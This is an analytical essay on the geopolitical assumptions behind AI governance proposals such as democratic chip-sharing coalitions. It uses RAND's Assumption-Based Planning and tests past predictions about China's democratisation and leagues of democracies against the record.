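# Geopolitical assumptions in AI governance proposals, and how earlier ones aged

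## What a geopolitical assumption is and how to test one

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, company rules, technical standards and agreements between states. Many of the more ambitious proposals rest on geopolitical assumptions, which are beliefs about states, their regimes or their relations that must hold for a proposal to work as described. For example, in June 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies share AI chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. This plan works only if the members stay democratic, keep trusting each other and control the chip supply.

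All three are now less certain. The V-Dem Institute, which scores countries on how democratic they are, says in its *Democracy Report 2026* that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included the company's own non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, though according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. As for supply, the US government was moving in January 2026 to let the American chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, a step Amodei condemned in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China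 Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Chips matter here because they supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Many leaders of AI companies expect models to follow scaling laws, meaning that they will keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add compute, data and size. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and much of the geopolitical argument is about who would have it first. Adam Segal wrote in *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if the scaling laws hold.

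### Five kinds of assumption

Most geopolitical assumptions in AI plans concern one of five things:

- The type of regime each state has and will keep. The chip-sharing plan needs democracies to remain democracies; another plan might need an autocracy to liberalise.
- The reliability of allies. Members have to believe that a partner will not cut them off, as Washington did to foreign users of Fable and Mythos for two and a half weeks.
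- The intentions of rivals. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman point out in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some analysts are sure China is racing to beat the United States to the frontier, while others think it is concentrating on putting existing technology to work. Confident advice usually has one of these answers buried in it.
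- The distribution of power: who leads, by how much and for how long. President Trump said in a June 2026 interview, which Ya Libnan quotes, that the US is "leading everybody by a lot". A plan built on that lead needs it to last.
- The ability to check compliance, or verification. A cap on compute is worth little if a state can hide a data centre.

These interact. With strong verification, a treaty needs little faith in the rival's intentions. With none, it needs a great deal.

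Even states that want only safety find it hard to read each other's intentions because of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Suppose one government builds military AI purely to protect itself. Its neighbour sees the data centres but not the motive, so it builds military AI too. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry and builds more, and the two end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

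Scholars dispute how strong the security dilemma is and whether states can escape it. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose argument *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) restates, thought its strength depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to make that distinction harder to draw, since the same chips can run cyberdefence or cyberattack. Cooperation is also more likely when a state loses little by being cheated, which is one reason verification matters, since catching a violation early limits the damage. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right, any plan that relies on reassuring a rival starts at a disadvantage, whereas Jervis's view implies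 that the design of the agreement and of the technology can affect the odds of cooperation.

### Assumption-Based Planning

In the late 1980s the US Army was working on doctrine for wars up to 30 years away, in an exercise called Army 21. Its planners had been projecting trends forward to a likely future, which is reasonable in a stable period, but the Cold War was ending. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institution, developed an alternative, which *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes in five steps. The planner takes an existing plan and asks what has to be true for it to work, rather than trying to guess the future.

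The first step is to list the plan's assumptions and identify the load-bearing ones, whose failure would force a major change in the plan. (The term "load-bearing" comes from Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*; the 1993 report uses "important".) The Army assumed it would fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent heavily on preparing to, but this assumption was not load-bearing because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing because the doctrine could not work without it. RAND and the drafters of the doctrine agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight unstated. Dewar and colleagues published a sample of them and thought that only the unstated ones in that sample were arguably load-bearing.

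The next step is to check whether the assumption is vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event, even an unlikely one, could break it within the period the plan covers. For decades the Army had assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. RAND's researchers could list several ways for that to end: an invasion, a request from the Europeans to leave, a change in American public opinion, or the disappearance of the Soviet threat. The Soviet threat did disappear, though Dewar and colleagues concede that nobody would have ranked this as the most plausible.

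To make people rely less on current trends, the RAND team asked 16 analysts and Army officers to imagine that they had slept for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army was now for. Their questions showed what they thought could change. One question was whether the United States was still the world's policeman, and much of the Army's role depended on the answer.

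The remaining steps use the list to identify signposts, shaping actions and hedges. A signpost is an observable event that shows an assumption is starting to fail. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true or, occasionally, to break it. A hedge is an action taken now that will still be useful if the assumption fails. In Dewar's example, someone with an unreliable car has a dinner date. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is a hedge.

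Good signposts are hard to find in politics. In one of the Army 21 scenarios, the United Nations became the world's peacekeeper. A single UN intervention would be weak evidence of that change, and the workshop participants could not name any one event that would confirm it. Published measurements help. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, the Liberal Democracy Index for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, a drop about three times as large as any other country's that year. A coalition could set a threshold on such an index in advance and agree what happens when a member crosses it.

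Applied to the chip-sharing plan, the method might give something like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members stay democratic | A member's democracy score falls below an agreed level | Require legal limits on AI surveillance as a condition of entry | Agree rules for suspending a member before anyone needs them |
| Members keep trusting each other | One member cuts off another's access to models or chips | Promise notice and consultation before any cut-off | Keep some compute and a usable model at home |
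| Members control the supply | Rivals buy or make comparable chips | Coordinate export licences | Prepare safety measures that work without a lead |

A planner can wait for a signpost only if it will appear early enough for the response to take effect. Otherwise, the response has to start now. The Commerce Department's order took effect within a day, so a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on those models and had no substitute ready would have had no time to find one.

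The best-known case of this sort of thinking is Royal Dutch/Shell's planning for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The oil company was considering a very expensive platform that made sense only if gas prices stayed high. An informal European agreement held prices up by limiting Soviet suppliers to 35 per cent of the market. Shell's planners asked what would end the agreement, and sketched a scenario in which the Soviet Union restructured and opened to the West. They named people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. The company cut the platform's costs and did not buy oil fields while prices were high. After oil prices fell, it bought reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

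This is the kind of story people retell because it came out well, and most of the evidence for the method consists of such stories. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and they propose the weaker test of whether planners find it useful. Dewar adds that prevented surprises are difficult to count. So the method, which gives no probabilities of its own, is best treated as a disciplined way of asking questions.

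### The assumptions that AI proposals leave out

The nearest thing to this exercise for AI policy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, took five proposals:

- OpenAI's 2023 account of how it handles frontier risk
- "Zero Trust AI Governance", from three American civil society groups
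- an academic paper by 24 scholars on regulating frontier AI
- SB-1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024
- a framework by four US senators for reducing extreme risks

The CSET researchers broke each proposal down by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They identified its assumptions by checking whether those parts fit together. For instance, a proposal that has auditors inspect models assumes that auditors exist and have the skill and access to do it. The researchers derived three questions from these checks and asked them of every proposal: which risks matter and who should have primary oversight, whether the people given tasks can carry them out, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the goal.

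The proposals share several assumptions about domestic capacity. Four of the five depend on a government with enough technical talent, and four on a working industry of outside auditors, which CSET says is far from mature. All five need information to flow between developers, users and government. The proposals agree much less on technical assumptions. Only three assume that developers can prevent their models from being stolen or leaked, and only SB-1047 depended on developers being able to shut a model down completely. Narayanan and colleagues advise policymakers to start with the assumptions that several proposals share, since that work is useful whichever proposal is adopted.

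But all five proposals are centred on the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that many international perspectives are missing. No shared assumption in their tables concerns an ally, a rival or a type of regime. A blank means only that a proposal does not explicitly address a point, so the proposal may still rely on an unstated assumption, the kind RAND found most worth looking for. SB-1047, for example, could bind only developers within reach of California law, so it could protect against catastrophe only if developers elsewhere were behind, careful or under similar rules. The senators wanted sellers of compute to scrutinise foreign customers, which helps only while those customers have to buy from sellers Congress can regulate. They later turned their framework into a bill whose title, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, contains an assumption about the distribution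 of power.

CSET is not unusual in this. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), another think tank, observed that few experts had explored how strategic rivalry would constrain international institutions for AI. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* does compare plans for the whole world, but mainly on technical grounds: how soon advanced AI will arrive, and how hard it is to make it reliably do what people intend.

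### Marking an old prediction fairly

Looking at earlier geopolitical assumptions can help show which kinds tend to be wrong. This takes some care, because mistakes often seem more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time.

A prediction needs a date and a stated outcome. Dewar and colleagues note that without a time horizon every assumption is vulnerable. A forecast with no deadline can also never be proved wrong, because the outcome could still happen later. The outcome must be just as precise, since "the country will remain a democracy" could be true on one measure and false on another. The Pew Research Center lists three organisations that rate American democracy, using different criteria. Freedom House looks at political rights and civil liberties, for example, while the Economist Intelligence Unit also counts political participation and political culture. An old prediction that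 lacks a date or a measure should often be marked "too vague to score".

Whether a policy was right is a separate question from whether the forecast behind it was correct. The RAND team drew a similar distinction for the Army, between reading the world correctly and deciding what to do about it. A government might open trade with an autocracy in the hope of political reform, see none, and still have been right to trade. A warning that something could happen does not become a failed forecast if it never happens. In 1987 RAND pointed out that proposed Army doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that America would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army revised the doctrine to address this. Dewar reports that the lead later became more secure, but RAND had warned only that it could be lost. Some warnings also prevent what they warn of, and then look like false alarms.

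The hardest problem is selection, because people remember confident predictions that failed badly and forget dull ones that came true. A collection of famous mistakes can therefore show how a kind of assumption fails and what its believers overlooked, but it cannot show how often such assumptions fail. Measuring that requires a complete set of forecasts, all written down beforehand and all scored, which is how researchers measure forecasting accuracy.

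## The prediction that trade and growth would make China democratic

Regime convergence is the prediction that autocracies, above all China, would become liberal democracies as they traded and grew rich. It had a lot of support in Washington around 2000, when Congress was deciding whether to give China permanent normal trade relations before it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). Some supporters wrote down dates by which they expected the change, so the prediction is easier to check than most geopolitical assumptions.

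The argument has four steps:

1. Trade and foreign investment make China grow.
2. Growth produces a large, educated middle class.
3. The middle class wants secure property and fair courts, and then a say in government.
4. The ruling party gives way, because refusing costs too much.

Believers expected the internet to speed up the last two steps by making censorship impossible.

### From Lipset to Clinton

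The middle steps come from modernization theory, which the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset put into its modern form in 1959. Lipset pointed out that rich countries were much more likely than poor ones to be democracies. As Nathan (2016) summarises the theory, development enlarges the middle class, which supports democracy. Lipset himself wrote that wealth helps a country sustain democracy, which is a weaker claim than that wealth turns a dictatorship into a democracy. Much of the later debate is about this difference.

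Francis Fukuyama made a much broader claim. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), he argued that liberal democracy had no serious ideological rival left. He thought that modern science and industry push every society towards markets, but that economics alone does not lead to democracy, and he accepted that an authoritarian government could run a market economy well. He argued that the further push towards democracy comes from people's desire for others to recognise them as equals.

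In East Asia, Taiwan and South Korea seemed to show that trade and growth led to democracy. A short article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, gave Taiwan a freedom score of 25 out of 100 in 1973 and 33 in 1984, and by 1996 Taiwan had held a free presidential election. South Korea's score rose from 33 in 1974 to 84 in 1995. China was poorer than either, but it was growing fast and had begun to hold village elections.

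President Bill Clinton gave the best-known version of the argument on 8 March 2000, in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*. By joining the WTO, he said, China was agreeing to import economic freedom, and people with the power to realise their dreams "will demand a greater say". His second, less quoted argument was that the party would lose control over people as state firms shrank, because Chinese citizens had traditionally lived in government housing, worked in government factories and sent their children to schools run by those factories. In Shenyang, where factories were closing and people had protested, the local government had already allowed some limited voting.

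Clinton also pointed to the internet, comparing censorship of it to trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall". The number of internet addresses in China had grown from two million to nine million in a year.

Clinton's speech was more careful than its reputation suggests. He said that WTO membership would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform, though it would make China face the choice about reform sooner. He gave no date, so most of the speech is too vague to judge. His remark that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall is specific enough to judge, and it was wrong. *Freedom in the World 2017* (Freedom House, 2017) rated China's internet Not Free and reported that new cybersecurity laws, more surveillance and heavy sentences for microbloggers were discouraging people from speaking. Clinton also said that innovation and political empowerment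 would "inevitably go hand in hand" in a knowledge economy, but China has since become one of the two leading AI powers without politically empowering its citizens.

### The forecasts that carried dates

In 1996 Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor and former US assistant defence secretary, made a much more precise prediction, that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by 2015. This was a modest claim, because Partly Free is the middle of Freedom House's three categories, between Free and Not Free.

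Rowen (2001), in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*, based the prediction on income. Excluding countries that lived off oil and other raw materials, all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 per person in 1998 were at least Partly Free, and 28 were Free. Rowen assumed that Chinese income per person would grow by 4.5 per cent a year and reach $7,500 by 2020. He therefore moved his forecast of when China would be Partly Free to 2020, explaining that he had corrected his calculations. Rowen (2007), in *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?*, moved that date back to 2015 and predicted that China would be Free by 2025.

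In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel reached a similar answer from opinion surveys. They measured how many people in 73 societies held what they called self-expression values, such as tolerance, trust in others and a desire for political liberty. Democracy on paper tended to appear once more than 30 per cent of the public held these values, and democracy that worked in practice at about 45 per cent. China and Vietnam were outliers, less democratic than their publics' values implied. Inglehart and Welzel took this as a sign of pressure building up, and predicted that both countries would become liberal democracies within 15 to 20 years, and Singapore within ten.

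The results for 2015 come from Freedom House (2016) and China's latest score from Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026).

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rowen, 1996 | China at least Partly Free by 2015 | Not Free, 16 out of 100 |
| Rowen, 2001 | China at least Partly Free by 2020 | Not Free |
| Rowen, 2007 | China Partly Free by 2015, Free by 2025 | Not Free both times; 9 out of 100 in 2025 |
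| Inglehart and Welzel, 2005 | China and Vietnam liberal democracies by 2020–2025 | Both Not Free |
| Inglehart and Welzel, 2005 | Singapore fully democratic by 2015 | Partly Free |

Every one of these was wrong, and for China the movement was in the wrong direction.

China grew faster than Rowen assumed, so slow growth can't explain why the prediction failed. Freedom House listed China's income at about $7,600 per person in its report on 2015. Rowen's measure adjusts for China's lower prices, and on that measure income was higher and past his threshold. The first two steps of the predicted chain happened and the last, democracy, did not, which makes this an unusually clear test of a political prediction.

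Rowen's rule held in 31 countries out of 31, but none of them had a ruling communist party, so the sample contained no case like China. In a later lecture summarised by CADAL, an Argentine research centre, the political scientist Minxin Pei said that the legacies of totalitarianism "blunt and neutralize" the democratising effect of growth, and that China's leaders chose economic reform to keep one-party rule.

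In 2001, Rowen considered whether the link between income and freedom might fail in China. One argument was that the Chinese had never experienced democracy and preferred authoritarian order. He answered that people could have said the same, wrongly, about many of the new democracies. Another argument was that the party would stay legitimate as long as it delivered higher incomes. Rowen cited changes in China, including a more than thirtyfold increase in legal professionals since 1980 and laws that let citizens sue officials. But he also reported that the Communist Party was outside the jurisdiction of the ordinary courts. In hindsight, that fact deserved the most weight, though I doubt this was obvious at the time.

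Inglehart and Welzel called their theory probabilistic and compared it to the link between smoking and cancer, so one country's failure to democratize would not refute it. In *How Development Leads to Democracy* (2009), they wrote that China was nearing the level of self-expression values at which Chile, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan had become democracies. This time they gave no date, and they added that national democracy would not emerge while the party controlled the army and security forces. Welzel still defends the theory. His *Why the Future Is Democratic* compares cultural change to magma gathering under a crust, and concedes that such change cannot guarantee a transition at any particular moment. That may be true, but planners can do very little with a prediction that has no date.

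In 2012 the political scientist Larry Diamond wrote that China faced a "looming crisis of authoritarianism" that would create an opportunity for a democratic transition within two decades, so his forecast is still open. The Daily Times' *Is democracy in China's future?* reports that John Chin of Carnegie Mellon University later revisited Rowen's thesis and concluded that democratisation was not imminent.

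### Contemporaries who disagreed

Some China specialists doubted the prediction early on. Nathan (2003), in *China's Changing of the Guard*, used the term "authoritarian resilience" for the regime's survival since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and gave four reasons for it. Leaders now handed over power according to norms, officials rose more through merit than through factional ties, institutions had become more specialised, and citizens had some channels for complaint and participation.

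Nathan's conclusion has held up better than his reasons. The regime is still in power, but the norms of succession that came first on his list have largely gone. China removed the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping took a third term as party leader in 2022. Nathan had already wavered around the time Xi took power, when he remarked, in a passage quoted in *The Chinese Political Order*, that specialists increasingly agreed the regime's resilience was "approaching its limits".

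The journalist James Mann wrote in *The China Fantasy* (2007) that Americans debated two futures for China, a soothing one in which trade brings democracy and one in which the system collapses. He thought they were neglecting a third, in which China stays authoritarian and gets richer and stronger. He also questioned whether a growing middle class would push for democracy. China's urban middle class was a minority in a mostly poor country, so its members had reasons to prefer the party to free elections, which would give power to the majority.

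Later research partly supports Mann. Jie Chen surveyed residents of three Chinese cities for *A Middle Class Without Democracy* (2013) and found that middle-class people valued their individual rights but were mostly unenthusiastic about competitive elections, especially if they worked for the state. Across five waves of surveys from 2002 to 2019, Chinese support for liberal political values rose until the mid-2010s and then fell, with the steepest fall among educated people and those who followed the media most. If the government can change what the middle class wants, the third step fails without the government having to repress any demands.

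### Whether income causes democracy

The China forecasts relied on a worldwide correlation between income and democracy. Researchers accept that the correlation exists but disagree about what causes it. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued in 1997 that growth helps existing democracies survive but does not create new ones. Inglehart and Welzel thought that a 2003 paper by Carles Boix and Susan Stokes had refuted this argument by showing that growth both creates democracies and helps them survive.

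The best-known test came a few years later, in "Income and Democracy" (2008) by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared. Their main data covered up to 150 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000, with Freedom House's political rights ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated an equation of this form:

democracy now = *a* × democracy five years ago + *b* × log of income five years ago + period effect + country effect

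The period effect accounts for anything that affects all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War, and the country effect accounts for anything about a country that stays the same throughout, such as its colonial history. Without country effects, the equation mostly compares rich countries with poor ones, so the result reflects the fact that the United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia. With country effects, the equation tests whether Colombia becomes more democratic when it becomes richer, which is the relevant question for forecasting China.

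Without country effects, *b* was 0.072 and *a* was 0.706. Part of each gain in democracy carries over into the next period, so the long-run effect is 0.072 / (1 − 0.706), or about 0.245. Doubling a country's income would eventually raise its democracy score by about 0.17. With country effects, *b* fell to 0.010, and the long-run gain from doubling income fell to about 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Acemoglu and his co-authors got similar results when they used past savings rates and trading partners' growth to isolate changes in income that democracy had not caused.

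One explanation for why rich countries tend to be democratic is that events long ago put countries on different paths. Some colonies, for example, got institutions that later made them both rich and democratic. Wealth and democracy would then go together without either causing the other.

The test has weaknesses. The standard error on the second estimate was 0.035, so a short-run effect as large as the original 0.072 is just inside the usual margin of error. Many rich countries were also already at the top of the democracy scale by 1960, so growth could not raise their scores. Boix argued in 2011 that the effect reappears when the data go back to the nineteenth century, before those countries had democratised.

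Daniel Treisman's "Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover" (2015) also used longer records and found that income had an effect on democracy over 10 to 20 years. He argued that growth helps a dictator stay in office in the short run, and that higher income makes a democratic breakthrough more likely only after the dictator leaves. This suggests that a breakthrough in China would be more likely after Xi leaves, but none followed the changes of leader in 2002 and 2012, even though China was a middle-income country by the second. So even on the more favourable reading of the evidence, income changes the odds of democracy over decades, which was never enough to predict when China would become democratic.

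### The world trend

The prediction of regime convergence also covered other autocracies, and it included half-free countries becoming fully free. Freedom House rated 59 countries Partly Free in 2005. Since then, 19 of them have dropped to Not Free, and only nine have risen to Free and stayed there. Freedom House says this disproves predictions from the early 2000s of global momentum towards liberalisation. Established democracies did better, with 76 of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005 still rated Free.

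Freedom House reports in *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) that 21 per cent of the world's people live in countries it rates Free, down from 46 per cent two decades earlier. The V-Dem Institute counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 per cent of people living in autocracies, up from 50 per cent in 2005.

Freedom House gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The two totals count equally towards the label of Free, Partly Free or Not Free. V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts about hundreds of specific features of each political system, and uses a statistical model to adjust for experts who grade more harshly than others. Its Liberal Democracy Index combines ratings of the quality of elections, the freedoms they need, checks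 on the executive and the rule of law.

Population figures make the decline look very large, mainly because of India. Freedom House moved India from Free to Partly Free in 2020, and with more than a sixth of the world's people, India accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall from 46 to 21 per cent in the share of people living in Free countries. V-Dem's index also shows a larger decline when weighted by population. By that measure, democracy is back to its 1978 level and 30 per cent below its peak, whereas if every country counts equally, it is back to its 1995 level and only 10 per cent below its peak. The equal-weight measure is closer to a test of whether countries tend to democratise, while the population-weighted one describes the conditions people live under.

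A more basic objection is that both indices rely on judgement. In "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng used countable measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, how close the races are and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of global decline over the previous decade, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic as talk of backsliding spread. V-Dem researchers replied that such measures miss a leader who takes control of the courts and the press but keeps holding elections. They also reported little sign of growing pessimism in their experts' ratings.

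This dispute matters for claims about the last ten years, but it gives little support to the theory of regime convergence. The theory predicted a rise in democracy, and Little and Meng's measures are roughly flat. China scores very low on all of these measures.

### Whether engagement was ever a bet on democracy

Former officials and scholars disagree about whether US policy ever depended on China becoming democratic. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who had both worked on Asia policy under President Obama, argued in "The China Reckoning" (2018) that it did. They wrote that Washington had long assumed that commercial, diplomatic and cultural ties would change China's internal development and its behaviour abroad, and that neither had changed as expected. They also blamed hawks for assuming that American military power would discourage China from challenging the US position in Asia.

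Alastair Iain Johnston, a China scholar at Harvard, argued in "The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China" (2019) that critics of engagement had rewritten the policy's goals. Some officials hoped for liberalisation, but the main aim was for China to join international institutions and follow more of their rules. He argued that China had done this more than critics admit.

CFR Education, the teaching arm of the Council on Foreign Relations, treats Clinton's March 2000 speech as the clearest statement of his theory that economic integration would bring political change. In April Clinton (2000) said the answer was to let China in "and to let liberty spread from within". His trade representative, Barshefsky (2000), in *China's WTO Accession in American Pacific Strategy*, tied support for China's WTO membership to a long-term commitment to human rights. But Clinton (2000), in *President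 Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*, asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered, "Of course we don't." In May Clinton (2000) made a separate argument based on national security.

These speeches are weak evidence of what officials privately believed, because the administration was trying to win votes in Congress and liberty was a more appealing argument than tariffs. Some people with more at stake also thought the deal would help. Martin Lee, who led Hong Kong's Democratic Party, wrote to Clinton in support of it, and Ren Wanding, a dissident whom the Chinese government had imprisoned more than once, said it could be a new beginning.

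Democracy seems to have been one of several arguments for engagement, and the others did not all depend on it. Clinton's economic case was that China would cut many of its tariffs by half or more within five years, while the United States would only maintain the access that China already had. That case held whether or not China became democratic. His political claim was that letting China into the WTO would do more for freedom than shutting it out. China's freedom score of 9 out of 100 does not settle that claim, because nobody can observe how free China would have been outside the WTO.

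The Hoover Institution article's advice, by contrast, depended on China becoming democratic. The article predicted that China would become militarily more powerful as it grew, but still advised Washington to welcome that growth because political change in China would ease the conflict over Taiwan. China did become richer and better armed, but the political change that was supposed to make this safe did not happen.

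## Attempts to organise the world's democracies since 2000

Many people who expected autocracies to become democratic also expected the existing democracies to act together. Since 2000 there have been several attempts to form a league of democracies, meaning any general-purpose body through which democracies would act together in world politics. These attempts relied on the assumptions that democracies want much the same things abroad and that they keep their promises to each other better than other states do. Plans to share AI chips among democracies rely on the same assumptions.

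### The Community of Democracies

The first and most modest attempt came in June 2000, when Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, and Bronisław Geremek, Poland's foreign minister, brought more than 100 governments to Warsaw. The Community of Democracies' *Warsaw Declaration* (2000) committed them to free elections, independent courts, a free press and civilian control of the army. It also committed them to "the principle of non-interference in internal affairs", which made it hard to act when a member broke the other promises.

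Russia, Egypt, Qatar and Tunisia all took part in the 2000 meeting of democracies in Warsaw. Human Rights Watch complained in *Democracies Urged to Protect Rights* (2000) that including one-party states weakened the concept of democracy. The organisers hoped that borderline governments that endorsed the meeting's principles could later be embarrassed into following them. France refused to sign, as did Honduras, according to Bransten (2000), who reported from Warsaw. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, lobbied other governments to refuse too, and France attacked the meeting as an exercise of American "hyperpower".

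Theodore Piccone, who worked on the Community of Democracies for more than eight years, first in government and then as an outside expert, concluded in *Democracies* (2008) that it had "little to show for the effort". Its steering group made no public statement after Thailand's 2006 coup, although it did not invite Thailand to its next big meeting, in Mali in 2007. India and South Africa routinely blocked statements about particular countries. The group invited Russia and Egypt to Mali as observers, even though a panel of independent experts had advised against inviting either. It also gave Iraq full status against the panel's advice, a decision Piccone attributed to American insistence.

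The clearest success was the UN Democracy Fund, which the Community of Democracies backed early. The fund pays mainly for civil society projects, and governments had given or pledged over $95 million to it by 2008.

The Community of Democracies still exists. In its *Statement on the Fourth Anniversary of Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (2026), 15 members of its Governing Council condemned Russia's abduction of Ukrainian children. The United States and India were not among them, though both are on the Community's *Governing Council* list of members.

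### The Concert and the League

The next two proposals were mainly about security. Ikenberry and Slaughter (2006), in *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law*, set out a national security strategy for the United States after consulting nearly 400 people. They proposed a Concert of Democracies, which could authorise joint action, including the use of force, by a supermajority vote if the United Nations could not be reformed. Any state could join by making four pledges:

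- not to use force, or plan to use it, against another member
- to hold free, fair and multiparty elections at regular intervals
- to guarantee civil and political rights that independent judges can enforce
- to accept the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries must step in when a state cannot or will not protect its people from avoidable catastrophe

Senator John McCain made a similar proposal while running for president. *McCain Remarks* (McCain, 2007) called for a worldwide League of Democracies that could relieve suffering in places like Darfur, pressure the rulers of Burma and Zimbabwe, and impose sanctions on Iran. It would also give free market access to states that shared its values. McCain promised to call a summit of democracies in his first year in office, and 6abc reported that he told reporters in 2008 he had discussed the idea with the French and British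 leaders. He lost the election, and neither the League nor the Concert was created.

Supporters disagreed about what such a body was for. McCain said the League would complement the UN. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, whom Piccone quotes, said its hidden agenda was "to essentially kill the U.N." Ikenberry and Slaughter, in *Democracies must work in concert*, argued that a Concert would restrain Washington. They said Americans would have taken more notice if friendly democracies had voted against invading Iraq. A voting body could in theory serve either purpose, but a government seeking approval for its interventions would have little reason to join one that might refuse.

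The best-known critic was Thomas Carothers, who studies democracy at the Carnegie Endowment. *An Unwanted League* (Carothers, 2008) argued that most countries do not base their foreign policy primarily on their political system, and that region, economic needs, history and religion matter too. It said that Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa disagreed deeply with the United States about intervention and trade, and that joining a league would not change that, but leaving them out would make the league hollow. A league would also exclude autocracies whose help was needed, such as China on Burma and Russia on Iran's nuclear programme. *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (Carothers, 2008) recommended flexible partnerships for particular problems instead.

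McCain's own examples support this objection, because in each one a large democracy that the League would have needed declined to join the pressure. According to The New Republic's *Fantasy League*, Brazil opposed a UN resolution condemning Sudan's government over Darfur, South Africa opposed UN sanctions on Zimbabwe, and India kept silent during the Burmese junta's crackdown on protesters.

Another explanation is bad timing. *An International Organization for Democracies?* (2013) notes that critics found indifference or hostility almost everywhere outside the United States, even among the major European democracies, and treated this as a leading example of the damage done by the Iraq war. If the war was the main problem, the idea should have done better under a later president, whereas if Carothers was right about interests, it should have run into the same trouble again.

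### Technology clubs and democracy summits

The idea came back around 2020, this time because of China. In May 2020 the British government suggested a "D10", made up of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) plus Australia, India and South Korea. Its first job would be to find alternatives to 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The three additional countries attended the G7 summit in Cornwall in 2021, along with South Africa, and signed a statement on open societies, but the D10 never became an organisation.

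Later in 2020 Jared Cohen, who worked at Google, and Richard Fontaine, who had advised McCain on foreign policy, published "Uniting the Techno-Democracies" in *Foreign Affairs*. They wanted 12 democracies with strong technology sectors to share information and coordinate policy on matters such as chip supply and technical standards. Their list was the D10 without Italy, plus Finland, Israel and Sweden. No government set up this group either, but the proposal is the closest precedent for current proposals for an AI coalition of democracies.

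Ministers on the US–EU Trade and Technology Council met six times between September 2021 and April 2024, supported by ten working groups. They agreed on an early-warning system for chip shortages and a joint roadmap for evaluating AI. The council could do little to resolve a serious dispute that arose in 2022, when Congress angered European governments by limiting tax credits for electric cars to those assembled in North America. Its ministers did not meet in 2025.

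President Joe Biden's Summits for Democracy came closest to what McCain had promised. Biden invited about 110 governments to the first, held online in December 2021. The United States co-hosted the second in 2023 with Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia, and South Korea hosted the third in 2024. The guest list was again a problem, because Biden invited Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Iraq, all of which Freedom House rated Not Free, but left out Hungary and Turkey, both NATO allies. Only about 70 of roughly 120 invited governments endorsed the 2023 declaration.

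The most concrete results came from small groups within the summits. In 2023, for example, 11 governments promised to work together against the misuse of commercial spyware, and others joined later. The summits had no treaty and no way to enforce governments' pledges. The Carnegie Endowment found in June 2026 that no obvious replacement for the United States had emerged to convene the world's democracies, though some small regional groups had started work.

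The idea did somewhat better without Bush, since many governments were willing to attend. Getting them to make joint commitments was still difficult, as Carothers would have expected.

### Whether democracies make more reliable allies

There are good theoretical reasons to expect democracies to keep their promises. Voters can punish a leader who breaks one, and open debate helps allies anticipate a change in policy. Political scientists have mostly tested this on military alliances, because treaties and wars are well documented.

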